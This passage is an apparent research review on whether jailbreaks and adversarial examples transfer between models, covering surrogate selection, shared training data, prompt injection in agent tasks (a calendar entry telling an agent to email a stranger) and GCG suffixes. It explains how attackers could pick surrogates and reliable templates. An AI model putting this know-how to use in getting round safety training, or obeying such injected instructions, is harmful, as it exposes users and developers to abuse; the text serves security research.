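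The categories the models are trained on can also affect the attack itself. If the surrogate was trained to distinguish two similar dog breeds, the easiest way to make it misclassify a picture of one may be to shift the picture slightly toward the other. That change may have no effect on a target that wasn't trained on the second breed.

Richards and colleagues therefore changed the search so it couldn't rely on any one category. At each step, they hid a random selection of the surrogate's categories and averaged the resulting changes over 100 such selections. The number of shared categories then had almost no effect, and success rose smoothly with the amount of shared data, as people had originally expected.

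But they report results with this method only for CIFAR-100, Mini-ImageNet and part of ImageNet, and the ImageNet results come from a single run. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the correlation with shared data was already above 0.8. So these results don't explain why CIFAR-10 showed the opposite trend.

The changes to the pictures were also large. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as they usually do, this is nearly five times the limit Inkawhich and colleagues used. Overlap might affect subtler attacks differently.

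Overlap also affected how well adversarial training worked as a defence. This method trains a model on altered pictures, which normally makes it harder to fool. Richards and colleagues applied it to both surrogate and target on Mini-ImageNet. As the two shared fewer categories, the defence became less useful and then harmful, at worst lowering the target's accuracy under attack by 5.9 points. Sharing pictures made almost no difference to the defence's effect (correlation 0.01). A developer who tests a defence only against surrogates with the same categories could therefore overestimate how well it works.

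### Commercial services with unknown data

Someone attacking a commercial service can't control the data overlap and usually can't measure it. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack against image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They used the same 200 pictures per task for every combination.

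Some of the researchers' surrogates were trained only on a small dataset, while others were first pretrained on all of ImageNet. Pretraining exposes a surrogate to much broader data, presumably closer to what a large company uses, although nobody outside the companies knows how much the companies' data overlap with ImageNet. Pretraining also made the surrogates more accurate, by roughly 5%, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

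For object recognition, Mao and colleagues measured success in two ways. The misclassification rate is the share of altered pictures that the service no longer labels correctly. The matching rate is the share to which it gives the same wrong label as the surrogate. Pretraining lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 percentage points and raised the matching rate by 2.0. These changes are small, but the rates were also low. The average misclassification rate ranged from 6% on Alibaba's service to 23% on Google's, and the average matching rate ranged from 3% to 10%. In a second task, telling men from women, pretraining raised both rates by 1.9 points for pictures of women and 1.3 for pictures of men.

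Whether pretraining makes a surrogate better depends on the task and on the attacker's goal. Mao and colleagues suggest that a pretrained surrogate gives a more accurate direction toward a given category, but that its boundaries between categories lie in different places from the target's. They did not test this directly.

I trust the matching rate more as a sign that two models have learned the same things, since a service can mislabel a picture just because the picture is badly damaged.

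Mao and colleagues shifted each pixel up or down at random, without using the surrogate's gradient, until the surrogate made a mistake. Google's service then got 39.1% of the pictures wrong, more than under many of the purpose-built attacks.

The choice of surrogate mattered much less than the choice of target. The target service alone explained 64.5% of the variation in misclassification rates. Accounting for pretraining and other changes to the surrogate's training data raised this only to 65.6%, while adding the type of attack raised it to 89.9%. The surrogate's training explained more of the variation in the matching rate, for which the corresponding figures were 38.2%, 43.0% and 58.7%.

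### How much depends on the surrogate's random weights

Even an attacker with all of the target's training data has to start the surrogate from random weights. Katzir and Elovici measured how much these starting weights matter. They trained 102 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same data and architecture, varying only the starting weights. Two of the networks served as surrogates and the other 100 as targets. The researchers prepared pairs of attacks, one on each surrogate, with identical settings, and checked whether both attacks in a pair had the same result.

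The surrogates agreed in 80% of cases, or 82% when the target had to give one particular wrong label. But two surrogates counted as agreeing if both failed, and many of the attacks fooled none of the targets. When Katzir and Elovici left those attacks out, agreement fell to 27% and 14%, respectively.

They conclude that nobody can predict whether a particular attack will work on a particular target without knowing the target's weights, so transfer is of little use to attackers who must succeed. This conclusion is probably too strong, because their altered pictures lay so close to the surrogate's boundary that a tiny difference between networks could decide the result. A stronger attack would leave a larger margin.

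Their results also suggest a way to use the training data without relying on luck with a single surrogate. On MNIST, transfer rates varied far more between original pictures than between alterations of the same picture, with standard deviations of 0.18 overall and 0.02 within a picture. An attacker who had the data could train many surrogates, find which pictures fool most of them, and use only those.

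This would work less well if the attacker had the data but didn't know the type of model. Katzir and Elovici replaced the target networks with random forests, which combine many decision trees. A picture's transfer rate on the networks was a poor predictor of its rate on the forests (the correlation was only 0.24), although the average rate rose from 8% to 74%.

### What carries over to language models

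The distinction between sharing training examples and sharing a data distribution applies to text as well as images. Researchers studying language models also need to compare models trained on the same amount of data and repeat each training run. The numerical results from image classifiers don't carry over to language models.

Researchers can count how many labels two image classifiers share because each classifier chooses from a fixed list, whereas a chatbot can write anything. The nearest equivalent to shared labels may be agreement about which requests to refuse, but that depends mainly on post-training, and there is no fixed list of requests to compare. *Position* (2025), a paper on the state of research into attacks on language models, argues that the problems have become less clearly defined and harder to evaluate than they were for classifiers. Companies also keep updating their models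 as new attacks appear, so an experiment on a commercial chatbot may be impossible to repeat.

The attacks differ too. Most of these experiments limit how much each pixel can change, so researchers can apply the same limit to every surrogate. Jailbreaks have no such limit, and an attacker can rewrite the whole request. One jailbreak may therefore transfer better than another because it is a stronger prompt rather than because the surrogate and target models have more in common.

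The networks that showed the clearest benefit from shared pictures were trained on each one 200 times. In pretraining, a language model is typically trained on most documents only once or a few times, so it has less opportunity to pick up quirks from any one of them. If repetition explains the results on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, sharing individual documents should matter less for language models, except for texts that appear in the corpus many times. Post-training datasets are much smaller, and developers can train on them repeatedly, so the effect could be stronger there.

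## Do language models trained on the same data break on the same prompts?

Pretraining a language model costs so much that few researchers can pretrain dozens for one experiment. In an October 2026 preprint, Chang and colleagues instead started from base models that another group had pretrained and released. They know of no earlier study that gave the same safety training to two models pretrained separately on the same data and then tested whether the same jailbreaks worked on both.

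The base models come from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai et al., 2025), which studied whether small models can be used to predict which pretraining data will produce the best large ones. The study pretrained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 data recipes, 14 model sizes and three seeds. The largest 75 base models, three for each recipe, have 1 billion parameters and were each trained on 100 billion tokens.

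Chang and colleagues post-trained each of the 75 pretrained models twice, with the same examples in a different order, which gave 150 models. Of the possible pairs, 75 share a pretraining run, 300 come from separate runs of the same recipe, and 10,800 come from different recipes.

Every model then answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each. Of these, 2,000 came from WildJailbreak, a public collection. The other 1,212 came from HarmBench, a benchmark in which each jailbreak inserts one of 300 harmful requests into one of 91 templates. A template is reusable text, such as a role-play, that works with any request.

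### Measuring agreement between two models

A model's profile lists its non-refusal rates on all 3,212 prompts. If it refuses in seven of 20 coherent answers to a prompt, for example, its rate there is 0.65. If two models have rates *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* on prompt *i*, and average rates *ā* and *b̄*, the correlation between their profiles is

*r* = Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*bᵢ* − *b̄*) / √[Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)² · Σ(*bᵢ* − *b̄*)²].

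This is 1 if the two models' rates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if there is no linear relationship between them.

But 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a rate. A model that would answer a prompt 65% of the time in the long run could easily answer it 55% or 75% of the time in 20 tries. Even two identical models would therefore have a measured correlation below 1. Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904, which starts by measuring how consistent each profile is from one set of answers to another.

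To do this, Chang and colleagues split a model's answers into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones, make a profile from each half, and compute the correlation *h* between the two. Each half has only ten answers per prompt, so it is noisier than the full profile. A standard formula adjusts for that and gives the full profile's reliability:

ρ = 2*h* / (1 + *h*).

If *h* is 0.90, for example, ρ is 1.80/1.90, or about 0.947. The corrected correlation between models *a* and *b* is then

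*r* / √(ρ*ₐ* · ρ*_b*).

The uncorrected correlation was 0.933 for a typical pair of copies and 0.771 for a typical pair of separate runs on one recipe. If all four models have a reliability of 0.947, dividing by that figure gives corrected correlations of about 0.985 and 0.814, close to the published 0.985 and 0.813. Noise therefore accounts for most of the apparent disagreement between the copies, but most of the disagreement between the separate runs was real.

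One check suggests the correction works well. The researchers repeated the post-training of twelve models, keeping the examples in the same order and changing only how the computers divided the work. The correlation between the old and new versions was 0.945 before correction and 0.9999 after. But the correction can't remove errors the judge makes repeatedly, such as mistaking the same kind of refusal for an answer in both models.

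### The run matters more than the recipe

The correlations given earlier for the 25-recipe experiment are averages of these corrected values. The correlation is 0.984 for copies, 0.811 for separate runs of the same recipe, and 0.779 for runs of different recipes. A separate run therefore lowers the correlation by 0.173, and a different recipe lowers it by a further 0.032. The first drop is 5.4 times as large as the second, with a 95% interval from 4.0 to 7.2.

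The order was the same for all 25 recipes. Every pair of copies had a higher correlation than any pair of separate runs on the same recipe, but the range of correlations for those runs overlapped widely with the range for runs on different recipes. This surprised Chang and colleagues, who had written beforehand that they expected the recipe to matter at least as much as the seed.

As noted earlier, any two profiles agree to some degree, so a correlation of 0.811 is less high than it may sound. On the HarmBench prompts, the researchers estimated how strong each template was against a given model and how readily that model refused each request, then subtracted both to isolate the model's reaction to particular combinations of template and request. The correlation between these reactions was 0.946 for copies, 0.421 for separate runs on one recipe, and 0.365 for different recipes.

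A model's profile partly reflects its recipe. By comparing a model's profile with the average profiles of other runs on each of the 25 recipes, the researchers identified the correct recipe in 24 of 50 cases, when guessing would get two. Identifying the run was much easier. For each of the 75 runs, the profile closest to one copy's was always the other copy's.

Earlier work on random seeds gave mixed evidence. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to the existing Pythia family of models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. It reports that language modelling was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. However, the Pythia models were base models with no safety training, and average performance can stay the same while individual answers change. Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some recipes, accuracy on most tasks varied between their largest runs with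 a standard deviation of up to two percentage points.

According to Chang and colleagues, a study of BERT, an older language model, found that changing the pretraining seed affected individual predictions less than changing the fine-tuning seed did. In the jailbreak experiment, the pretraining seed mattered far more. They also cite a 2026 study by Lu and colleagues, who split one pretraining run into branches that differed only in the last 1% of tokens. After identical post-training, the branches refused differently. The data could have caused this, but each branch is also a partly new training run.

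### What a surrogate would be worth to an attacker

An attacker cares less about correlations than about whether a prompt that works on the surrogate will work on the target. Chang and colleagues call a prompt reliable for a model if the model fails to refuse it at least 90% of the time. The table shows how often a prompt that was reliable for one model was also reliable for another, along with three other comparisons an attacker might make.

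| | Copies of one run | Separate runs, same recipe | Different recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt reliable on one model is also reliable on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Second model's average rate on the first model's most effective tenth of prompts, as a share of the first model's own | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| A template that leads another by 10 to 20 points on one model falls behind it on the other | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |
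| Corrected rank correlation of the 91 templates | 0.980 | 0.741 | 0.713 |

Without a surrogate, an attacker who picks a prompt at random has about a 22% chance of picking one that is reliable on the target. This figure comes from the copies, where 16.2% of all prompts were reliable on both models. Those were 75.0% of the prompts that were reliable on any one model, so about 0.162/0.750, or 22%, of all prompts were reliable on an average model. Picking a prompt that is reliable on a surrogate raises the chance to 59% if the surrogate was trained on a different recipe, 61% if it was trained on the target's recipe, and 75% if it is a copy of the target's own run.

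An attacker who knows nothing about the target's recipe can thus get most of the surrogate's benefit, and learning the recipe adds about two percentage points. Even this gain is uncertain, because the intervals for the two figures overlap. However, all of the models had the same safety training, so these surrogates were probably better than a real attacker's would be.

The figure for copies is below 100% partly because the 0.9 threshold is strict. If a prompt's true success rate is near 0.9, its measured rate can fall above or below the threshold by chance. In more than 240,000 comparisons of a prompt on two copies, there was only one case where the prompt worked at least 90% of the time on one copy and at most 10% on the other. This happened in about 0.2% of comparisons between separate runs on one recipe and about 0.4% between different recipes.

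An attacker who can make only one attempt might choose the template with the highest success rate on the surrogate. That template was also the best on the target in 67% of pairs of copies, but in only 27% of pairs of separate runs on one recipe, which is still far better than guessing among 91 templates. Chance also affects these results, because each template's success rate came from only 5 to 24 prompts. A template that leads by more than 20 points is a safer choice, since separate runs reversed such leads only 8.9% of the time.

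About 0.4% of the prompts, or roughly a dozen, worked reliably on all 150 models. An attacker who knew which ones would hardly need a surrogate for models like these.

### How often a model breaks

The data recipe had a larger effect on overall weakness. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in the models' average non-refusal rates to the recipe, 32% to the pretraining run, and 19% to the order of the post-training examples.

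The 49% estimate for the recipe's share is very uncertain because it is based on only 25 recipes. Its 95% interval is 12% to 70%, and the interval for the pretraining run is 16% to 59%, so we can't be confident that the recipe matters more. The estimates also depend on the judge. With a second automatic judge, Qwen3Guard, the recipe's share fell to 23%, compared with 49% for the run.

The recipe also explains a large share of the variation in non-refusal rates, but that variation is fairly small. After the researchers corrected for refusals that the judge had missed, the average non-refusal rate ranged from about 25% for the most robust recipe to 35% for the weakest. Someone who tried random prompts until one worked would need about four attempts against the most robust recipe and three against the weakest. An attacker who is allowed several attempts can also learn from them how weak the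 target is.

This finding is more useful to developers who want to choose safer pretraining data, but they would need to train several models with each recipe. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, the recipes ranked in the opposite order to their six-model averages 23.4% of the time.

### Retraining with the same seed

If separate runs on the same data have different weaknesses, an attacker might try to reproduce the target's run exactly. Chang and colleagues tried this with one of the released base models. They had its data and code, and recovered its seed by checking that it produced exactly the released starting weights. They then pretrained the model twice more, and each run took about 745 GPU-hours.

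Neither attempt reproduced the original. GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order, which slightly changes the rounding errors. In a separate test, runs with identical settings differed by a few millionths of the size of the weights after the first training step, and by about 2% after 100 steps. By the end of a full run, the distance between the new weights and the original's was 94% of what a different seed would produce.

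The jailbreak results were similar. The original and its two same-seed reruns had an average correlation of 0.844 with each other, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds on this recipe and 0.985 for copies. Repeating the seed closed about 18% of the gap between runs with different seeds and copies. This may overstate the seed's effect, because on harmless prompts the runs with the same seed agreed slightly less than runs with different seeds (0.819 against 0.851).

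Even an attacker with the complete corpus, code and seed therefore probably couldn't recreate the target's trained weights. Their surrogate would likely differ from the target almost as much as a model from any other training run on the same data.

The researchers also tested the two things the seed controls, starting weights and data order. One new run combined the first released model's starting weights with the second's data order, and another did the reverse. The correlation was 0.822 for pairs that shared starting weights, 0.822 for pairs that shared data order, and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. The researchers detected no effect of starting weights or data order.

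Two runs with the same data order see the same documents in the same sequence, yet they agreed no better than runs with different data orders, which may have shared much less text. One of the recipes, Dolma 1.7, contains 2.3 trillion tokens, and each run used only 100 billion. If the seed also decides which part of the corpus a run sees, two runs with different data orders might have only about 4% of their text in common.

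This evidence is weaker than the nearly identical figures suggest. The researchers did only one new run of each kind, and the results shifted considerably when they left out one base model at a time. The standard errors from this check were 0.04 for data order and 0.05 for starting weights, so an effect as large as the recipe's (0.032) could easily have gone unnoticed.

### What differs inside the models

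Models from separate training runs seem to refuse in similar ways but on different prompts. Chang and colleagues looked for a refusal direction in twelve models trained with the same recipe. This is the direction in a model's internal encoding that separates harmful requests from harmless ones on average, and removing it makes the model stop refusing most requests.

The refusal directions of separate runs were almost at right angles, so removing one run's direction from another run's model did nothing. But when the researchers first rotated one model's encoding to line up with the other's, removing the other run's direction had, on average, 90% of the effect of removing the model's own. The models had much the same mechanism in different coordinates, as in Gupta and colleagues' example of two networks with rotated encodings.

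The researchers then measured how far each prompt pushed a model along its refusal direction, and replaced these values with those from another run. This raised the agreement between the two runs' profiles about halfway from the level usual for separate runs to the level for copies. So roughly half the disagreement comes from differences in how strongly each run's refusal mechanism reacts to a given prompt. They tested this on only one recipe and at only one point in the network.

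### How different are the 25 recipes?

The small effect of changing the recipe would tell us little if the recipes were nearly the same, and many of them are close relatives. Magnusson and colleagues made most of the 25 by filtering or mixing a few large collections of text:

| Main source | Recipes | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 10 | The original, six stricter selections from it, and three mixes with Dolma 1.7 |
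| Dolma | 6 | Dolma 1.7, four versions of it without code, maths, Reddit or instruction data, and an extended version of Dolma 1.6 |
| Falcon | 6 | Falcon alone, Falcon with more web pages from Dolma 1.7, and four selections from that mix |
| FineWeb | 2 | Two ways of cleaning or selecting web pages |
| C4 | 1 | Web pages from April 2019 |

The DCLM, Falcon and C4 collections all come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and so does part of Dolma. Two recipes counted as different may also be versions of the same collection, such as Dolma without code and Dolma without Reddit, which share most of their sources. The correlation of 0.779 is therefore an average over pairs of related collections, and no pair shows what would happen if two models were trained on completely different texts.

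One comparison suggests that overlap between recipes hides part of the effect of data. Chang and colleagues looked separately at DCLM-Baseline and two of its mixes with Dolma, which share much of their text. Among these three, changing the recipe lowered the correlation by only 0.009, compared with 0.032 across all 25 recipes. A new run had 18.5 times as large an effect as a new recipe. But when they gave models from the same three recipes different safety data, the recipe's effect rose to 0.034 and the ratio fell to 5.2. The main result's ratio of 5.4 is therefore specific to its recipes and safety training.

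Models from more distant recipes aren't always less correlated. Models trained on C4, which comes from a single month of web pages, had an average correlation of 0.786 with models from other recipes, slightly above the overall average. The recipe made a much larger difference for models trained on the 3% of DCLM-Baseline that a classifier rated most educational. They had a correlation of 0.794 with each other but only 0.647 with models from other recipes. Changing the recipe lowered their correlation by 0.146, nearly as much as changing the run did (0.179), compared with an average of 0.027 for the other 24 recipes.

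Every document in this unusual recipe is also in DCLM-Baseline, but the recipe's models learned something different, presumably because the strict selection left out most other kinds of text. Someone trying to match a target's data may therefore need to match the proportions as well as the sources. If the target's corpus is this unusual, knowing about it could help an attacker much more than the average suggests.

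In a test closer to a real attacker's situation, Chang and colleagues compared their models with the released, post-trained version of OLMo 2 1B, a separate model of about the same size. DCLM-Baseline makes up most of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining data. The six models trained on DCLM-Baseline had an average correlation of 0.671 with it, compared with 0.636 for all 150 models. Using the target's main data source helped a little, but the researchers give no interval for the difference, which comes from a single target.

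### Changing the safety data

When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples for one recipe, copies of one run still agreed more than separate runs did. But the models with the new examples agreed poorly with the original models.

Two models from the same pretraining run, one with the old safety examples and one with the new, had a correlation of 0.558, while models from separate runs with the same safety examples had a correlation of 0.814. Changing the safety data therefore had a larger effect on which prompts worked than changing the pretraining run did, which is the opposite of what Chang and colleagues had expected. They limit their main conclusion to models with the same post-training.

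Nearly all of the drop came from the WildJailbreak prompts. The correlation between the old and new versions of the same run was 0.390 on those prompts, compared with 0.821 on the HarmBench prompts. The old safety data included almost 50,000 examples from WildJailbreak, and the new data included none. The original models were therefore trained on prompts similar to the test prompts, which probably affected which test prompts still worked on them.

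An attacker who has the target's pretraining corpus but not its safety data could be missing the more useful of the two. In this test, even a surrogate from the target's own run poorly predicted which WildJailbreak prompts would break the target if it had learned to refuse from different examples. On the HarmBench prompts, sharing a run still helped considerably, with a correlation of 0.821 compared with 0.684 for separate runs. How much the safety data matter therefore depends on whether they resemble the attack. The test used only one alternative set of safety data and did not vary the preference data.

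### Fixed prompts, judges and model size

Chang and colleagues tested a fixed list of published prompts, whereas most transfer attacks adapt their prompts to a surrogate. A suffix optimised on a surrogate may exploit quirks of that model's training run, as Nakkiran's altered pictures did, or patterns that other runs also learned. We can't tell from the results for ready-made prompts which of these would happen, or whether a shared corpus would matter more for optimised attacks.

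The judge, WildGuard, also made many mistakes. In a sample of jailbreak responses from the 150 models, it classed 55% as non-refusals, while human labellers classed only 30% that way. It rarely missed a response that complied, but the labellers agreed with only about half of its non-refusal labels. The "reliable" prompts are therefore those that worked according to WildGuard, and some of them would be useless to an attacker.

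Mistakes like these could make copies look more alike than they are, because copies give nearly identical answers, which the judge may misread in the same way. To check this, two of the researchers labelled responses from four models by hand. With these labels, the average uncorrected correlation was 0.635 for copies and 0.479 for separate runs. The difference of 0.156 supports the claim that copies are more alike, although it is smaller than the judge's difference of 0.203 on the same responses and its interval is wide, from 0.036 to 0.294.

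All four of these models came from one recipe, so the evidence that changing the recipe has a small effect comes only from automatic judges. The effect was about the same with Qwen3Guard as the judge, which gave correlations of 0.987, 0.842 and 0.815 for the three kinds of pair. The drop in correlation for a new run was about 5.6 times the drop for a new recipe.

Lastly, the models are tiny by current standards. On the main recipe, the researchers repeated the comparison between copies and separate runs with smaller models. The gap was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. This might mean that separate runs become more alike as models grow, as the convergence hypothesis predicts. But most jailbreaks worked on the smallest models, so results varied less between prompts, and that alone could lower the correlation between separate runs. With Qwen3Guard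 as the judge, the gap was smallest in the smallest models.

A test with larger models would be expensive. Chang and colleagues mention ten models with 7 billion parameters that differ only in their starting weights, each of which took about 15,000 GPU-hours to pretrain. Separate runs at the scale of a commercial chatbot would cost far more, and an outsider who can't afford one has to find an existing model to use as a surrogate.

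## Does better transfer within a model family show that shared data matters?

An attacker who has to use an existing model as a surrogate will probably look first at the target's family, because many developers let anyone download small versions of their models. Attacks sometimes transfer much better within a family than outside it. But models in a family have much more than training data in common, so this doesn't by itself show that shared data matters, although people often take it as evidence that it does. Attacks have also failed to transfer between two models of the same family.

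### From a small Qwen model to larger ones

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) studied prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in something a model will read, such as an email. The models acted as agents with access to tools. For example, a user might ask about a calendar event whose entry contains an instruction to email a stranger. The tests ran in AgentDojo, a simulated set of email, banking, travel and messaging services. A program checks whether the agent sent the email, so nobody has to judge the wording of its reply.

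The researchers prepared their injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. They used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the automated search behind the 2023 suffixes, to find meaningless text to put around the hidden instruction. Some texts had to work in only one situation, and others in 18 at once.

Hofer and colleagues use two measures of success. The attack success rate is the share of all attempts that work, while Success@N is the share of test cases in which at least one of N separate attempts works, with N set to 4. One kind of attack on GPT-5 had a success rate of only 4.7% but worked at least once in 30% of test cases.

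These are the attack success rates for the text prepared on Qwen3-4B:

| Model attacked | Text made for one situation | Text made for many situations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

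The surrogate's own rates are high because the researchers tested transfer only on 20 cases where the attack had already worked on Qwen3-4B. Over all 80 cases in the study, the surrogate's rates were 23.0% and 24.1%.

On Qwen3-32B, the text made for many situations kept about 76% of its success, while the text made for one situation kept 40%. This fits the guess that an attack that must work on many inputs relies more on patterns other models also learn.

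### Some targets are harder to attack

The larger Qwen3 models may simply be easier to attack than GPT-5 and Claude. We can check this for GPT-5 because Hofer and colleagues also attacked it directly. They had GPT-5 write injections and revise them after seeing how the target responded. These attacks succeeded at most 4.7% of the time against GPT-5 itself and about 45% of the time against Qwen3-4B. Since even attacks made for GPT-5 usually failed on it, we can infer little from the failure of Qwen's attacks about how much the two models have in common.

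GPT-5's resistance also seems to have little to do with its corpus. Injections disguised as urgent orders from an administrator often worked on Qwen3-4B, but GPT-5 tended to ignore them and continue with the user's task. It also often asked a clarifying question, which defeated attacks that needed it to act immediately. Developers normally teach such habits in post-training. Hofer and colleagues also cite a public red-teaming competition in which 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen failed on every closed model.

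The high rates may also overstate transfer. A plain instruction without optimised text worked on Qwen3-4B about 25% of the time in the messaging tests and 20% in the banking tests, though almost never in the other two. If larger Qwen3 models also follow some plain instructions, part of their 22–36% isn't due to the optimised text. To measure how much transferred, we would have to subtract the success rate of plain instructions on the same models and cases.

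### What the Qwen3 models share

Model size alone doesn't explain the results, because attacks transferred to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Hofer and colleagues conclude that differences in architecture and training are the main barrier to transfer between families. That seems reasonable, but "training" covers several things.

According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba pretrained the whole family on one corpus of about 36 trillion tokens. The models also share a tokenizer and went through related post-training. Alibaba trained the smaller ones, including the 4B model, partly on the outputs of the two largest, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B, so the surrogate had learned from the models it was later used to attack.

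The tokenizer alone could affect transfer considerably. GCG chooses its text token by token, and a model with another tokenizer may split the same text differently. Even on the surrogate itself, Hofer and colleagues had to discard candidates that produced different tokens when they converted the text back into tokens.

Comparing Qwen3 with GPT-5 and Claude changes the corpus, the tokenizer, the post-training and the general strength of the target at once. Comparing models within Qwen3 keeps most of these the same but changes the size and the trained weights, so neither comparison changes only the data.

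### Open relatives of closed models

Attackers would most like a good open surrogate for a closed commercial model. Google releases its open Gemma models alongside its closed Gemini models, and OpenAI released gpt-oss, which is open, alongside its closed GPT models. Outsiders know very little about whether each company's open and closed models have the same training data.

Google titled its 2024 paper on the first Gemma models *Gemma: Open Models Based on Gemini Research and Technology*, which refers to shared methods but doesn't identify shared training documents. Google has also said Gemma 3 uses the same tokenizer as Gemini 2.0. It hasn't published a list of training documents for either family, so nobody outside the company can calculate the overlap.

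OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss (2025) describes a text-only corpus of trillions of tokens, with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge. OpenAI reused the filters that had removed hazardous biological and chemical material from GPT-4o's pretraining data, so the two models' data went through at least one of the same steps. The gpt-oss tokenizer is an extended version of GPT-4o's. But OpenAI hasn't said how many documents the two training sets share.

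Hofer and colleagues tested attacks on Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they prepared all the attacks in their transfer comparison on Qwen3-4B, so they have no figure for transfer from Gemma to Gemini. The attack text they made for many situations worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash 7.7% of the time, which they suggest may mean that Gemini has more in common with Qwen than GPT-5 does. Gemini might also just be easier to attack.

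*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen et al., 2026) trained an attacker model against gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B together. Within five attempts per request, the attacker succeeded on 96.7% of requests to GPT-4o and 93.1% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it worked nearly as well on Google's model as on OpenAI's. This differs from transferring a fixed text because the attacker adapts to the target's replies.

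Even a direct test of transfer from Gemma to Gemini would be hard to interpret. If attacks transferred well, the reason could be the models' shared data, tokenizer or post-training methods. If they failed, a filter in front of Gemini might have blocked attacks that would have worked on the model itself. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) mostly leave closed models out of their analysis because they couldn't see the filters or hidden instructions around GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or know whether OpenAI had already patched those models against the attack.

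### When transfer fails within a family

Meade and colleagues instead tested suffixes on 13 open models. They report how much a suffix adds to a model's rate of harmful answers, which avoids counting requests the model would have answered anyway. For example, if a model answers 8% of harmful requests without the suffix and 30% with it, the gain is 22 percentage points. A separate model, Llama-Guard, classified each answer as harmful or not.

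The researchers first used the combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models that had worked best as surrogates in 2023. The resulting suffixes worked to some extent on MPT-7B-Chat, which comes from another developer and was pretrained separately. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average gain was zero.

They then prepared suffixes on the harder models themselves. Suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat didn't transfer reliably to Llama-2-13B-Chat, or vice versa. Meta pretrained these two models separately on the same mix of 2 trillion tokens, with the same tokenizer, and gave them similar safety training. This suggests that shared training data isn't enough to make attacks transfer reliably.

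However, the suffixes barely worked even on the models they were made for. The researchers made three suffixes on Llama-2-13B-Chat and tested them on the 25 requests used in the search. Two produced no harmful answers. The average gain across all three was 4 points, so the third must have added about three harmful answers. With so few successes on the 13B model, there was almost nothing that could transfer to the 7B model. The failure shows that Llama 2 models aren't a convenient source of attacks on each other, but it's weak evidence about whether the two models share weaknesses.

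The type of safety training made a much clearer difference. The six of the 13 models trained with preference optimisation were very hard to attack. Most of the other seven, which had only supervised fine-tuning, were easier to attack, though OpenChat-3.5-7B also resisted suffixes from other models.

Models from different developers differ in many ways, so Meade and colleagues also made three models from Llama 2 7B, the base model of Llama-2-7B-Chat. All four share the same pretraining run and differ only in their post-training. With no suffix, the new models were nearly as safe as Llama-2-7B-Chat, giving harmful answers to between 0.2% and 4.8% of requests on average, compared with 0%. But GCG broke all three within its first few steps. Suffixes from other models transferred well to one of the three, Saferpaca-7B, but almost never to Llama-2-7B-Chat.

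This is good evidence that two models can share a corpus, and even pretrained weights, yet differ greatly in their resistance to the same attack. It doesn't prove that preference optimisation causes the difference. Saferpaca-7B's training data included only a few hundred safety examples, and Meta's safety training was far more extensive, so the amount of safety training may matter as much as the type.

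Later results are less consistent. The Qwen3 results show that attacks can transfer within a family when they work well on the surrogate. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made many more suffixes for each model and had more success against Llama-2-7B-Chat than against the newer Llama 3.2 1B.

Attacks can also transfer between families when the target is weak. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) prepared 30,000 jailbreak prompts on three large models and gave them to six very small ones. Transfer rates varied, but the malicious prompts produced unsafe answers often enough to stand out from harmless prompts. Their defence has a small model draft answers to a prompt and checks those answers before the prompt reaches the large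 model. It lowered the rate of missed jailbreaks by 32.4% on average compared with a filter that reads only the prompt. One of the small models, Meta's OPT-125M, is a base model that was never trained to refuse, so it could give unsafe answers without sharing any particular weakness with the large models.

### Inherited weights

Attackers have a better surrogate if the target's developer started from a model that anyone can download. Many companies fine-tune a released chat model for their own product. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that jailbreaks prepared on the released model transferred better to its fine-tuned versions than jailbreaks prepared on unrelated models did.

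They tested eight released models, each with five fine-tuned versions. GCG prompts made on the released model succeeded about a third to just over half as often as those made with full access to the fine-tuned versions. In six of the eight cases, GCG did better on the target's own source than on an ensemble used without knowledge of the source. But for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the ensemble did better, by 40.2% to 24.4%. The ensemble's success rate on versions of Llama-2-13B-Chat was only 0.6%, another sign that two models in a family can respond very differently to the same attacks.

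Tan and colleagues call the released models "pretrained", but these models had already been through safety training, so their fine-tuned versions inherited refusal behaviour as well as what was learned in pretraining. The fine-tuning used general instructions, mathematics and programming, which were unlikely to change how the models refuse. These results therefore support the idea that copies of a model keep its weaknesses, as Chang and colleagues also found, but we can't infer from them how a separate model trained on the same corpus would behave.

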